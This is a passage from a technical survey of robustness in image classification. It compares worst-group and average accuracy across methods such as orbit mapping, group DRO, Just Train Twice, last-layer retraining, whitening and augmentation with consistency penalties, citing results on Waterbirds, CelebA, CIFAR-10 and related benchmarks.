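Augmentation beats adversarial training with the KL penalty by 5.7 points on average but loses to it by 6.3 points in the worst case, because it makes fewer errors but spreads them over more images. With augmentation, 44.7% of the images are classified correctly at every angle, and the average of 76.0% implies that the rest are classified correctly at 57% of the angles on average. With the KL penalty, that figure is only 39%. An image classified correctly at most but not all angles raises the average but counts as a failure in the worst case. The two rows for adversarial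 training without the penalty show this more clearly, since their averages differ by 0.1 points and their worst cases by 33.

Gandikota and colleagues improved on the augmentation in the table by rotating only some of the images in each batch and varying the interpolation, which raised the average to 82.2% and the worst case to 48.1%. This version beats the KL penalty by 12 points on average but still does worse than it in the worst case. A developer whose photographs are nearly all upright would care most about the first column, where the KL penalty does far worse than either kind of augmentation.

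### Orbit mapping

The best results in the table come from rotating each image to a standard orientation before passing it to the network. The orbit of an image is the set of all its rotated versions, and an orbit mapping is a fixed rule that picks one of them. If the rule picks the same version regardless of how the image was rotated, the network always gets the same input and must give the same output.

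The rule of Gandikota and colleagues uses the brightness gradient, an arrow at each point of the image in the direction in which brightness rises fastest. After a slight blur to remove noise, they add up the arrows along a set $Z$ of two circles around the centre of the image $u$:

$$v = \int_Z \nabla u(z)\,dz$$

Rotating the image rotates $v$ by the same angle, so the program can compute $v$ once and turn the image until $v$ points upwards, without trying all the angles. Roughly speaking, every image ends up with its brighter side at the top.

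If orbit mapping worked perfectly, average and worst-case accuracy would be equal. In a second experiment, on 3D point clouds, a network with a similar alignment step scored 73.5% on both, while augmentation alone gave 72.9% on average and 28.9% in the worst case. Rotating a point cloud only changes its coordinates, so no information is lost. Rotating an image requires interpolating between pixels, which changes the gradients slightly, so two versions of one photograph can end up at different angles. Without augmentation, the worst-case accuracy of orbit mapping on images was 68.6% with bilinear interpolation, 74.5% with a smoother method, and 34.6% with the crudest method, which copies the nearest pixel. The rule is also unstable when $v$ is close to zero.

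Orbit mapping also lowers accuracy on unrotated images, from 94.0% to 88.0%. Most objects in CIFAR-10 are upright, and the rule discards this regularity because it may rotate two cars to different angles. On photographs of skin lesions, which have no natural orientation, accuracy fell by half a point or less. Worst-case accuracy on these photographs ranged from 82.3% to 88.6% across the methods, with orbit mapping the highest. The averages hid most of this difference, since they all fell between 90.8% and 92.1%.

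A later version of the work, *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (2022), combined the mapping with a network that pools its features over four rotated copies of the image. With augmentation, this combination reached 90.1% average accuracy and 82.7% worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10.

In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) replaced the gradient rule with large pretrained models. Their method generates several versions of an image, scores how typical each one looks, and passes the most typical one to an existing classifier without retraining it. This extends the idea to changes such as lighting and 3D viewpoint. They also warn that the chosen version may look unlike anything in the training data. The classifier can then make the same mistake at every angle, which would make its average and worst-case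 accuracy equally low.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

Measuring accuracy for each group requires knowing which group each image belongs to. Medical images, for example, often come with the patient's age and sex but no record of what else is in the picture.

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) looked for failing groups among 22,281 chest X-rays. The classifier had to detect an enlarged heart, and its overall accuracy was 87%. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the images into 15 clusters, based on the classifier's predictions and features from a separate vision-language model. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on the patient and image records.

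Some of that difference comes from the clustering method. In the worst cluster, the classifier called almost every image positive, so it identified 98% of the enlarged hearts correctly but only 2% of the normal ones. Clustering on predictions can group false positives together, which guarantees a cluster with low accuracy. The share of patients with an enlarged heart also varied much more between clusters (8% to 61%) than between recorded groups (10% to 24%), and this alone changes the accuracy.

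Another cluster, largely men with a high body mass index, is more worrying. The classifier was right on 89% of the cluster, slightly above its overall accuracy, but it detected only about 10% of the enlarged hearts, give or take 10 points. A cluster's accuracy is an average over healthy and sick patients, and most patients in this cluster were healthy. Groups should therefore be defined by the label as well as the nuisance factor.

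A failing group can also stay hidden when every attribute is labelled but nobody checks combinations of attributes. *CIFA* (Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that classify faces as male or female. On the UTKFace dataset, a ResNet-50 averaged 92.3%, and its lowest score for any single image condition was 86.6%, for brightly lit photographs. When demographic attributes were combined with image conditions, the worst combination scored 65.9%. That score somewhat overstates the problem, because the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be too low, and the percentages are consistent with groups of only about 30 to 50 images (65.91% is 29 out of 44). With 44 images the standard error is 7 points, so the gap is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

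### Better benchmark scores, same gap

Larger models and datasets raise average scores fairly reliably, but it is less clear whether they help the worst group. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compares models trained on 1, 10 or 100 billion different examples, where all models see the same total number of examples, counting repeats. One test was Dollar Street, which groups its images by household income. For the large model, going from 1 to 100 billion examples raised the mean of the four income groups from 49.8% to 51.0%. Accuracy for the lowest income group stayed at 33.7%, while the highest rose from 63.4% to 64.1%, so the gap widened from 29.7 to 30.4 points. The smallest model's gap narrowed from 32.5 to 29.0 points, but a gap of about 30 points remained at every model size.

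In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that classify images by matching them with text descriptions. They measured average accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, the model must tell city cars from country cars, and the background and a nearby object can each mislead it.

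In 26 comparisons where only model size changed, the larger model did better on ImageNet 25 times, by 2.6 points on average. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars fell by 4.2 points on average, but it rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, so the effect of size is better described as erratic than harmful. The larger version of one model gained 3 points on ImageNet, while its worst-group accuracy dropped from 82.4% to 34.4%. The larger version of another gained 2 points, and its worst-group accuracy rose from 52.8% to 79.2%. Choosing between these models by ImageNet score would therefore leave worst-group accuracy more or less to chance.

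Average and worst-group accuracy can also rise together. *$A^2$* (2026) reports Waterbirds results for classifiers built on DINOv2, a family of networks pretrained on unlabelled images. From the smallest network to the largest, average accuracy rose from 88.7% to 97.8% and worst-group accuracy from 72.7% to 92.8%. A rising average is therefore weak evidence that the worst group has either improved or declined, and the only way to find out is to measure each group's accuracy.

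### Paying too much for the worst group

The opposite mistake is to look only at the worst group. CivilComments is a set of online comments that a classifier must label as toxic or not, with groups based on the label and on which demographic identities the comment mentions. Zhang and colleagues report these results:

| Method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.1% | 58.6% |
| Correct-N-Contrast (contrastive) | 81.7% | 68.9% |
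| Just Train Twice | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 89.0% | 69.8% |

The contrastive method, which chooses its training pairs to break the spurious correlation, gained 10 points on the worst group and lost 10 on average. In 1,000 comments with the mix used for the average, that loss means about 183 errors instead of 79. Some loss is to be expected when a classifier gives up a shortcut, but Just Train Twice, which trains a second network with extra weight on the examples that the first got wrong, made the same worst-group gain and lost only one point on average. Most of the contrastive method's loss was therefore avoidable. On CelebA, the contrastive method roughly matched group DRO on the worst group, with 88.8% against 88.9%, but its average accuracy was 4 points lower.

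Worst-group accuracy can also rise while precision, the share of images assigned to a class that belong to it, falls. Yang and colleagues found that across the models they trained, higher worst-group accuracy tended to go with lower precision on the worst class. In a made-up example, 20 of 1,000 men are blond, about the proportion in CelebA. One classifier finds 10 of the 20 and wrongly calls 5 others blond, so its worst-group accuracy is 50% and its precision is 67%. A second finds 18 of the 20 but wrongly calls 98 others blond. Its accuracy is 90% on both blond and non-blond men, but only 18 of the 116 men it calls blond are blond, a precision of 16%. A disease test with that precision would send about five healthy people for treatment for every sick one.

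### Which numbers to report together

A change in worst-group accuracy is ambiguous, because a different group may come last afterwards. Suppose a new training method raises the worst group from 60% to 80% while another group falls from 75% to 65%. The first group gained 20 points, but the minimum rose by only 5. The change in the minimum cannot exceed the gain on the initially worst group, and the two are equal only if that group stays last. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a paper on prompts for language models, separates these two quantities. The paper also uses the mean over the worst quarter of the groups, which is less noisy than the minimum and useful when there are dozens of groups.

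For a classifier tested under colour and rotation shifts, a reasonable set of numbers is:

- the accuracy and the number of test images for every group, or at least for the worst few if there are very many
- average accuracy, with the weights stated, and the average with all groups weighted equally
- precision for each class, if false alarms are costly
- for rotation, accuracy on unrotated images, the average over angles, accuracy at the worst angle, and per-image worst-case accuracy, along with the range of angles, the step size and the interpolation method
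- the same numbers for an ERM network with the same architecture and pretraining, since the results for ERM vary so much between studies

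## Baselines to run first, and how to tune and compare them

A new loss for colour or rotation shifts should beat more than ERM. Four simpler methods already recover most of the worst-group accuracy that ERM loses on Waterbirds and CelebA, and they differ mainly in the group labels they need:

| Method | What it does | Group labels on training images | Group labels on validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
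| Group balancing | Gives every group the same total weight | All | For tuning |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with high loss | All | For tuning |
| Just Train Twice | Gives more weight to the errors of a first network | None | For tuning |
| Last-layer retraining | Refits the last layer on balanced held-out images | None | For fitting and tuning |

None of the four can make up for tilts that are missing from the data, because they only shift weight among existing images.

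### Balancing the groups

Reweighting multiplies the loss of each image by a weight that is inversely proportional to the size of its group. With $n$ training images, $m$ groups and $n_g$ images in group $g$, the weight is

$$w_g = \frac{n}{m\,n_g}$$

In the 2-versus-7 task, the 500 digits in the untypical colour get a weight of 10 each, and the other 9,500 get 0.53 each. Each of the four groups then contributes a quarter of the total loss. With these weights, colour no longer predicts the class, and the factor by which it changes the odds falls from 19 to 1.

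Resampling has the same effect on average by drawing images from each group equally often. Subsampling discards images until every group is as small as the smallest, which would leave only 1,000 of the 10,000 digits. Without group labels, a developer can still balance the classes, but this does nothing in the digit task because there are already as many 2s as 7s.

Balancing stops working if training goes on too long. Once the network fits every training image, all the losses are close to zero and weighting them hardly matters. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) resampled the groups of Waterbirds equally and got 68% worst-group accuracy at the end of training, against 69% for ERM. Of the checkpoints saved during training, the one with the best worst-group validation accuracy reached 77%. On CelebA the difference was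 larger, with 49% at the end and 84% at the best checkpoint.

Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, also keeps the network from fitting everything. Sagawa and colleagues tuned both weight decay and the stopping point, and their resampled networks reached 88.0% on Waterbirds. But on MultiNLI, where the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, resampling scored 64.8% on the worst group, below ERM's 66.4%. The resampled network fitted the rarest group very closely but the others less well.

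### Group DRO

Balancing sets the weights by group size, but a small group may be easy and a large one hard. Group DRO sets them by the current loss. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average training loss in group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\, L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g q_g = 1$$

For a fixed network, the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so this is the worst-group loss on the training set. Jumping from one group to another at every step makes training unstable, and Sagawa and colleagues therefore move the weights gradually:

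1. Pick a group $g$ at random, each with equal probability, and draw an image from it.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that image and $\eta_q$ a step size, then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Update the network with the gradient of $\ell$, multiplied by $q_g$.

Suppose the four digit groups start with weights of 25% each, and the losses are 0.1 each for red 2s and green 7s, 2.0 for green 2s and 1.5 for red 7s. With a large step size of 0.5, one update per group raises the weight of green 2s to 39% and that of red 7s to 31%, and lowers the other two to 15% each. If the losses stay the same, another round gives 52% for green 2s, 32% for red 7s and 8% for each of the others. In practice, the loss on green 2s falls as their weight rises, and the weights settle. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

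For convex losses, some choice of fixed weights can match group DRO, though finding it is as hard as solving the original problem. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points where group DRO has a worst loss of 0.6 and every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0.

Group DRO has the same weakness as balancing when the network fits every training image. With standard weight decay and full-length training, its worst-group accuracy was 76.9% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, where ERM's was also 41.1%. Weight decay 10,000 times the usual strength raised Group DRO's Waterbirds figure to 84.6% but lowered ERM's to 21.3%. A network that can't fit every image has to get some wrong, and under ERM those errors fall on the smallest group because they raise the average loss least there.

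Even then, the smallest group (56 waterbirds on land) lost 15.4 points of accuracy between training and test, while the largest lost 1.0. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training concentrates more on the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%, and a wider search over settings gave 91.4%.

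The groups don't have to be exactly right. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the algorithm had the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

### Just Train Twice

Labelling every training image by group is expensive. Just Train Twice uses a first network to guess which images are the exceptions:

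1. Train a network with ERM, but stop early or use strong weight decay so that it does not memorise the training labels.
2. Collect the set $E$ of training images that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second network with the loss of every image in $E$ multiplied by a factor $\lambda$.

If the first network in the digit task relies only on colour, $E$ contains exactly the 500 digits in the untypical colour, and $\lambda = 19$ balances the groups. If the first network trains for too long, $E$ is empty and the second network is an ordinary ERM network.

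The method can't distinguish exceptions to the colour rule from wrong labels. Suppose 10% of the digit labels are flipped at random. The colour rule's predictions then differ from the labels for 950 digits in the typical colour, all of them mislabelled, and 450 correctly labelled digits in the untypical colour. About two thirds of $E$ would be wrong labels, and the second network would train hardest on those.

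Errors in the first stage also lower worst-group accuracy when the labels are correct. On the five-colour digits, Zhang and colleagues replaced the first network's predictions with the true colours, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.4%. It fell to 70.2% when they randomised 1% of these predictions and to 53.8% when they randomised 10%. Only about 240 of the 48,000 training images are real exceptions, so randomising 1% can add as many as 480 ordinary images to $E$.

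### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced as deep feature reweighting, leaves the ERM encoder alone. The version that Izmailov and colleagues use has these steps:

1. Train a network with ERM and discard its last layer.
2. Take held-out images with group labels, and draw a random subset with the same number from each group.
3. Compute the embeddings of these images and fit a logistic regression that predicts the class from them.
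4. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times, and average the weights.

The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so a subset balanced across the four groups has at most 532. Fitting a linear classifier to so few embeddings takes little compute and is worth trying before retraining a whole network with a new loss. This method uses the validation images for fitting, whereas group DRO and Just Train Twice use them only for tuning.

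The refit should use images that the encoder wasn't trained on. Jo and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 80.7% on CelebA for a version that refits on training images, while Izmailov and colleagues got 89% with held-out images. Presumably the encoder separates the classes better on images it was trained on, and the logistic regression learns weights that suit only those images.

### Better features or better weights?

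A network can fail on the worst group because its embeddings lack the core feature, or because the last layer gives that feature too little weight. Izmailov and colleagues separated the two by refitting the last layer of networks trained in different ways, always on balanced held-out images. Their worst-group accuracies before and after were:

| Training of the encoder | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
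|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69% | 91% | 44% | 89% |
| Group balancing, best checkpoint | 77% | 91% | 84% | 90% |
| Group DRO, last checkpoint | 68% | 88% | 66% | 90% |
| Group DRO, best checkpoint | 91% | 90% | 91% | 91% |

Before the refit, group DRO at its best checkpoint beat ERM by 22 points on Waterbirds and 47 on CelebA. Afterwards, the two were within 2 points on both datasets. Results were similar on four further datasets of satellite images, chest X-rays and text, where no group method beat ERM by more than one or two points after the refit. Group DRO's advantage therefore comes mostly from the weights in its last layer. The refit also repaired most of the damage from training too long, so the encoder keeps the core feature even when the last layer comes to rely on the shortcut.

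Higher worst-group accuracy than ERM is weak evidence that a new loss learns better features, though many papers rely on it. These results show that better last-layer weights alone can add 20 points or more. A proper test refits the last layers of the new encoder and an ERM encoder on the same balanced held-out images, then compares the results. Both encoders should have the same architecture, pretraining and training images. If the advantage disappears, the new loss improved only the last-layer weights. If several points remain over many seeds and on more than one dataset, the loss learned better features, and the finding of Izmailov and colleagues would not extend to it.

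Waterbirds is a poor dataset for this test. When Izmailov and colleagues fitted only the last layer of a standard network pretrained on ImageNet, it reached 88.2%. Training the encoder on Waterbirds as well raised this to 92.9%, so a better loss can add little. With a larger network and more pretraining data, the figures were 94.0% without encoder training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. A network without pretraining reached only 56%, even after they refitted its last layer, so the good features on this dataset come mainly from ImageNet.

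The finding may also fail for networks without pretraining. On the two-colour version of MNIST, where colour predicts the training label better than shape does, Jo and colleagues list 73.1% for group DRO and 59.8% for last-layer retraining. The gap suggests that the ERM encoder represents shape poorly here, but this is again the version that refits on training images, so the result isn't a clean counterexample. Refitting on held-out images worked on the five-class digits of Kirichenko and colleagues, but shape predicts the label better than colour in that dataset.

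Yang and colleagues object that ERM features are good enough only for some shifts. They balanced the data while training either the encoder or the last layer, and averaged the change in worst-group accuracy over datasets with the same main kind of shift. Under spurious correlations, balancing for the last layer raised accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing for the encoder lowered it by 0.3. Where some attribute values were merely rare, balancing for the encoder raised accuracy by 1.1 points and balancing for the last layer did not help. Neither helped when attribute values were missing from training. A gain of 1.1 points is weak evidence, but the pattern makes sense. If few training digits are tilted by 40 degrees, the encoder may never learn to represent them well, and no choice of last-layer weights can make up for that.

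A loss that improves only the last layer's weights can still be useful. Last-layer retraining needs held-out images from every group, and a developer who doesn't have them could use such a loss instead.

### Whitening

In 2026, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, found a way to improve the last layer without any group labels. A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to the embeddings of a trained network, usually with a penalty $\tau\lVert w \rVert^2$ on its coefficients. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the embeddings along their $k$-th principal direction, and $v_k$ the change in the score when an embedding moves by one standard deviation in that direction. The penalty is then

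$$\tau \lVert w \rVert^2 = \tau \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

so a direction with high variance is cheap to use. If colour has a variance of 25 in the embeddings and shape a variance of 1, the same influence on the score costs 25 times as much through shape. Whitening rescales the embeddings so that every direction has a variance of 1, and this removes the preference for colour. (Directions with almost no variance would be blown up into noise, so the authors use an adjusted estimate of the variances.)

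On Waterbirds, whitening raised the probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. The usual practice of scaling each coordinate separately did about 10 points worse than no scaling. Separate scaling probably does worse than whitening because it doesn't remove the correlations between coordinates. All these probes used the same encoders, so the gain came entirely from better probe weights, which fits the findings of Izmailov and colleagues. Whitening also improved last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, but not significantly on CelebA or MultiNLI.

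Whitening assumes that the shortcut is the direction with high variance. Holstege and colleagues note that this may be false on MultiNLI, where whitening made no significant difference to the plain probe. In a digit task where shape varied more than colour in the embeddings, whitening could push the probe towards colour. Whitening is very easy to try, but only accuracy measured on labelled groups can show whether it worked.

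### Optimal-transport reweighting

The method of Jo and colleagues, also from 2026, gives each training image its own weight and needs group labels only on the validation set. It first builds a reference set, mostly or entirely from the rare validation groups, such as waterbirds on land. Within each class, it then computes the optimal transport from the training images to the reference images, which is the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other when moving weight costs the squared distance between embeddings. The solution gives each training image $i$ a number $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had more weight. Images that resemble the reference set have a low $f_i$ and get a high weight:

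$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-f_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-f_j/\tau)}$$

The last step is a single round of ERM with these weights. On Waterbirds, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 6.3 for landbirds on water, where 1 is the weight of an image in ordinary training. Group balancing would give them 21.4 and 6.5. The weights also vary a lot within each group. For example, a waterbird on water gets more weight if the background includes some land.

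The method from Jo and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, against 90.6% and 89.3% for group DRO. Those differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so the method's advantage on clean data is that its training images need no group labels. When they flipped 30% of the Waterbirds training labels, group DRO fell to 52.2%, because mislabelled images have high losses and so get more weight. Their method fell only to 85.3%, since a landbird labelled as a waterbird still looks unlike the reference waterbirds. It needs a validation set with correct labels and images from every group, and Jo and colleagues leave open what to do when a group is missing from that set.

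### Choosing settings and checkpoints

Every method here has settings to tune, and their values can matter more than the choice of method. In two-colour MNIST, if the validation images have the same mix of colours as the training images, a network that uses only colour has an average accuracy of about 85% on them, compared with 75% for one that uses only shape. Picking the checkpoint with the best average accuracy therefore selects a network that relies on colour, even if training also produced one that uses shape.

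If the validation set has group labels, the best checkpoint to pick is the one with the highest worst-group accuracy. This works well only if the groups are large enough. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, so an accuracy near 90% on that group has a standard error of 2.6 points. If the validation set had the same group proportions as the training set, it would have only about 14, and a single error would change the group's accuracy by 7 points. The best score among dozens of checkpoints would then mostly reflect luck. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the validation set partly for this reason, and warn that tuning on a skewed one would be noisier.

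Without group labels, worst-class accuracy is a fairly good substitute for worst-group accuracy when selecting checkpoints. Yang and colleagues compared selection rules with an oracle that picks the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. Averaged over six datasets, worst-group accuracy was 1.8 points below the oracle's when they selected by worst-class accuracy and 15.0 points below when they selected by overall accuracy. On CelebA, the gaps were 5.0 and 18.6 points.

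I would not expect this to carry over to the digit task, though.

A rule that uses only colour is right on 95% of the 2s and 95% of the 7s, so its worst-class accuracy is a misleading 95%. Worst-class accuracy helps on datasets like CelebA because the failing group there belongs to a rare class.

Group labels matter even when they are used only for tuning. Just Train Twice scored 83.8% on Waterbirds and 81.5% on CelebA when Zhang and colleagues tuned it with group labels on the validation set. It scored 71.2% and 48.3% when Yang and colleagues used no group labels at all. Their CelebA score for ERM was higher, at 57.6%. Other differences between the two set-ups may explain part of the drop.

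Selecting by worst-group accuracy alone also has a drawback, because it tends to favour networks with low precision on some class. In the tuned comparison of Sagawa and colleagues, average accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.0% for ERM and 93.5% for group DRO. If false alarms are a serious problem, it is sensible to set a minimum precision, then choose the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy among those that meet it.

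### What two large benchmarks found

For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a benchmark for methods that train on several environments and are tested on a new one. They trained 45,900 networks with nine methods on seven datasets, and tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for every method in each test environment. Carefully tuned empirical risk minimization (ERM) matched or beat the best published results.

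One of the datasets rotates MNIST digits by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees, and the network trains on five angles and is tested on the sixth. ERM averaged 98.0%, against 97.2% for the best earlier method. ERM scored about 99% at the four inner angles, and 95.6% at 0 degrees and 96.7% at 75 degrees, the two angles where it had to extrapolate. The comparison with earlier work is not quite fair, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz divided all the MNIST digits among the angles, while the usual version repeats the same 1,000 digits at each. Still, a special loss for rotation can add little accuracy when the training angles surround the test angle.

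DomainBed also compared three ways to choose settings:

- by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments
- by accuracy on a whole training environment left out of training, for each environment in turn
- by accuracy on images from the test environment, which is an oracle because a real developer would not have them

On two-colour MNIST, the average accuracy of ERM ranged from 34.2% to 58.5% depending only on the rule used to choose its settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without such a rule is incomplete, and that papers should clearly mark any result that relies on an oracle.

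Yang and colleagues tried 16 random hyperparameter settings for each method in their benchmark, then reran the best one with three seeds. With no group labels in training or validation, mean worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets was 59.9% for ERM, 60.1% for Just Train Twice, 64.5% for group DRO (which in this case treats each class as a group) and 66.2% for last-layer retraining.

Last-layer retraining did especially well on Waterbirds, with 89.0%, probably partly because the validation set shows half the birds of each type on land and half on water. Balancing the classes there also balances the groups. CelebA's validation set isn't balanced this way, and the same method scored 73.7%, well below the 89% that Izmailov and colleagues got with group labels.

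### Why group DRO scores 78.6% in one paper and 90.6% in another

Published figures for the same baseline on the same dataset can differ by more than most claimed improvements. These are worst-group accuracies for group DRO on Waterbirds:

| Where the figure appears | Set-up | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Standard weight decay, full-length training | 76.9% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Tuned weight decay, group adjustment and stopping point | 91.4% |
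| Izmailov and colleagues | Tuned, last checkpoint | 68% |
| Izmailov and colleagues | Tuned, best checkpoint | 90.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three seeds | 89.9% |
| Jo and colleagues | Table of baselines | 90.6% |
| Park and colleagues | Copied from the benchmark of Yang and colleagues | 78.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | No group labels in training or validation | 73.1% |

Variation between seeds could explain the gap between 89.9% and 90.6%, since the first figure has a standard deviation of 0.6 points over seeds. The two figures come from different runs, although the ERM and Just Train Twice rows for Waterbirds and CelebA are identical in both papers. Jo and colleagues evidently combined baselines from more than one source.

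The 78.6% is harder to explain. The different ways of averaging over groups can't be the cause, because they don't affect the worst group. The architecture can't be the cause either, since Sagawa, Izmailov, Yang and their colleagues all used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Missing group labels presumably aren't the cause, because the benchmark's figure without them is 73.1%, which suggests that the 78.6% comes from runs that had them.

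The most likely cause is regularisation. Group resampling shows the same drop, from 88.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' tuned runs to 77.7% in the benchmark. Izmailov and colleagues, who stopped early but did not tune weight decay for this method, got 77%. On CelebA, where early stopping alone is nearly enough, the benchmark's 89.0% for group DRO is close to Sagawa and colleagues' 88.9%. Waterbirds also needs very strong weight decay and the group adjustment, and the benchmark's 16 random settings may have missed that combination. The benchmark also trained for 5,000 steps on Waterbirds, compared with about 11,000 (300 epochs) in the original experiments.

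How good a new method looks depends on the baseline. Park and colleagues add a penalty on the embeddings to a worst-group loss and report 91.2% on Waterbirds. That is 12.6 points above the group DRO figure in their table, 1.3 points above that of Zhang and colleagues, and 0.2 points below the best result of Sagawa and colleagues. Measuring what the penalty itself contributes would require running the same code with and without it, and tuning both versions equally hard. If a group DRO baseline with a ResNet-50 and full group labels scores well below 90% on Waterbirds, it probably needs more tuning before it is compared with a new loss.

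## Augmentation and consistency penalties for known rotations and colour changes

None of the baselines can help with digits rotated by 40 degrees if the training set contains no such images. But a developer who knows the nuisance factor can make the missing images, because software can easily rotate or recolour an image. Data augmentation means training on these altered copies with their original labels. A consistency penalty also raises the loss when the network gives different outputs for the original and the copy, because both show the same object.

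### The recipe

At each training step, the program does the following for every image $x_i$ in the batch:

1. Draw a transformation, such as a rotation by up to 45 degrees and a new colour, and apply it to get a second version $x_i'$.
2. Keep the label $y_i$ for both versions.
3. Compute the network's output for both.
4. Update the parameters to lower the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times the difference between the two outputs.

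The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\, \ell(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i) + \lambda\, h\big(f_\theta(x_i), f_\theta(x_i')\big) \Big]$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is plain augmentation. The first term can also use the original image, or both versions.

There are two common choices for $h$. One is the squared distance between the logits, which are the scores that the last layer computes before the network turns them into probabilities. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities $p$ for the original and $p'$ for the copy:

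$$D_{\text{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_k p'_k \log \frac{p'_k}{p_k}$$

Suppose a network gives an upright 2 a 90% probability of being a 2, and the same digit rotated by 40 degrees a 60% probability. Both predictions are right, but the KL penalty is 0.31, whereas it would be zero if the probabilities were equal. The KL penalty and the squared distance between logits differ most when the network is confident. If the logits are (5, 0) for one version and (10, 0) for the other, the probabilities are 99.3% and 99.995%. The KL divergence is then at most 0.03, while the squared distance is 25.

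Neither penalty depends on the label, so both are zero when two outputs are wrong in the same way. A very large $\lambda$ pushes training towards a network that gives every image the same output, because such a network has zero penalty.

The transformation in step 1 can be a single random draw or the worst of several. In worst-of-$k$ training, the program draws $k$ transformations of each image and keeps the one with the highest loss or penalty. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml mostly used $k = 10$, because $k = 20$ took about three times as long and improved accuracy only slightly.

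The colour transformation has to be independent of the class. If the program paints every digit red or green with equal probability, colour stops predicting the class. This has the same effect as balancing the groups, but it needs no group labels and works even if the training set has no green 2s.

### Why robustness to rotation need not cost accuracy

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml proved that, under certain conditions, a network can cope with every rotation without doing worse on ordinary images. By contrast, researchers have constructed examples where making a network robust to tiny changes in pixel values unavoidably makes it do worse on ordinary images, even with infinite data.

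Let $G(x)$ be the transformation set of $x$, which contains $x$ and its rotated versions. The ordinary loss and the robust loss are

$$L_{\text{nat}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)], \qquad L_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{x' \in G(X)} \ell(f(x'), Y)\Big]$$

The main condition is that the probability of each label is the same for every image in a transformation set. The best possible prediction is then also the same for every image in the set, so there is a predictor $f^*$ that minimises the ordinary loss and ignores rotation. Since its output is constant over each set, its worst case is no worse than its ordinary case. For any other predictor $f$,

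$$L_{\text{rob}}(f^*) = L_{\text{nat}}(f^*) \le L_{\text{nat}}(f) \le L_{\text{rob}}(f)$$

where the last step holds because $G(X)$ includes $X$ itself. So $f^*$ minimises both losses. If another predictor also minimises the robust loss, the two ends of the chain are equal, and it must minimise the ordinary loss too.

The second part of the theorem is that, for a suitable loss, every minimiser of the ordinary loss is invariant if every version in each set also occurs in the data. ERM would therefore be enough with unlimited images at all angles. Augmentation and penalties matter because real datasets are finite.

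The proof also assumes that the network can represent any invariant function, that training finds the best one, and that the transformation sets of different objects don't overlap. Real training also departs from this set-up because some photos are already tilted. A photo tilted by 30 degrees ends up at 60 degrees if the program rotates it by another 30, so the search covers more angles than it needs to.

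Colour in the digit task violates the main condition, because changing the colour of a sloppily written digit changes its label probabilities. A network that ignores colour therefore loses some accuracy on data like the training data, unless every digit's shape is perfectly legible.

### What the penalty adds on photographs

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml tested the recipe on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The worst case is per-image accuracy over the grid of 775 rotations (up to 30 degrees) and shifts, and the figures are means over five runs:

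| Training | SVHN, original images | SVHN, worst case | CIFAR-10, original images | CIFAR-10, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.5% | 18.9% | 92.1% | 9.5% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 94.0% | 82.6% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
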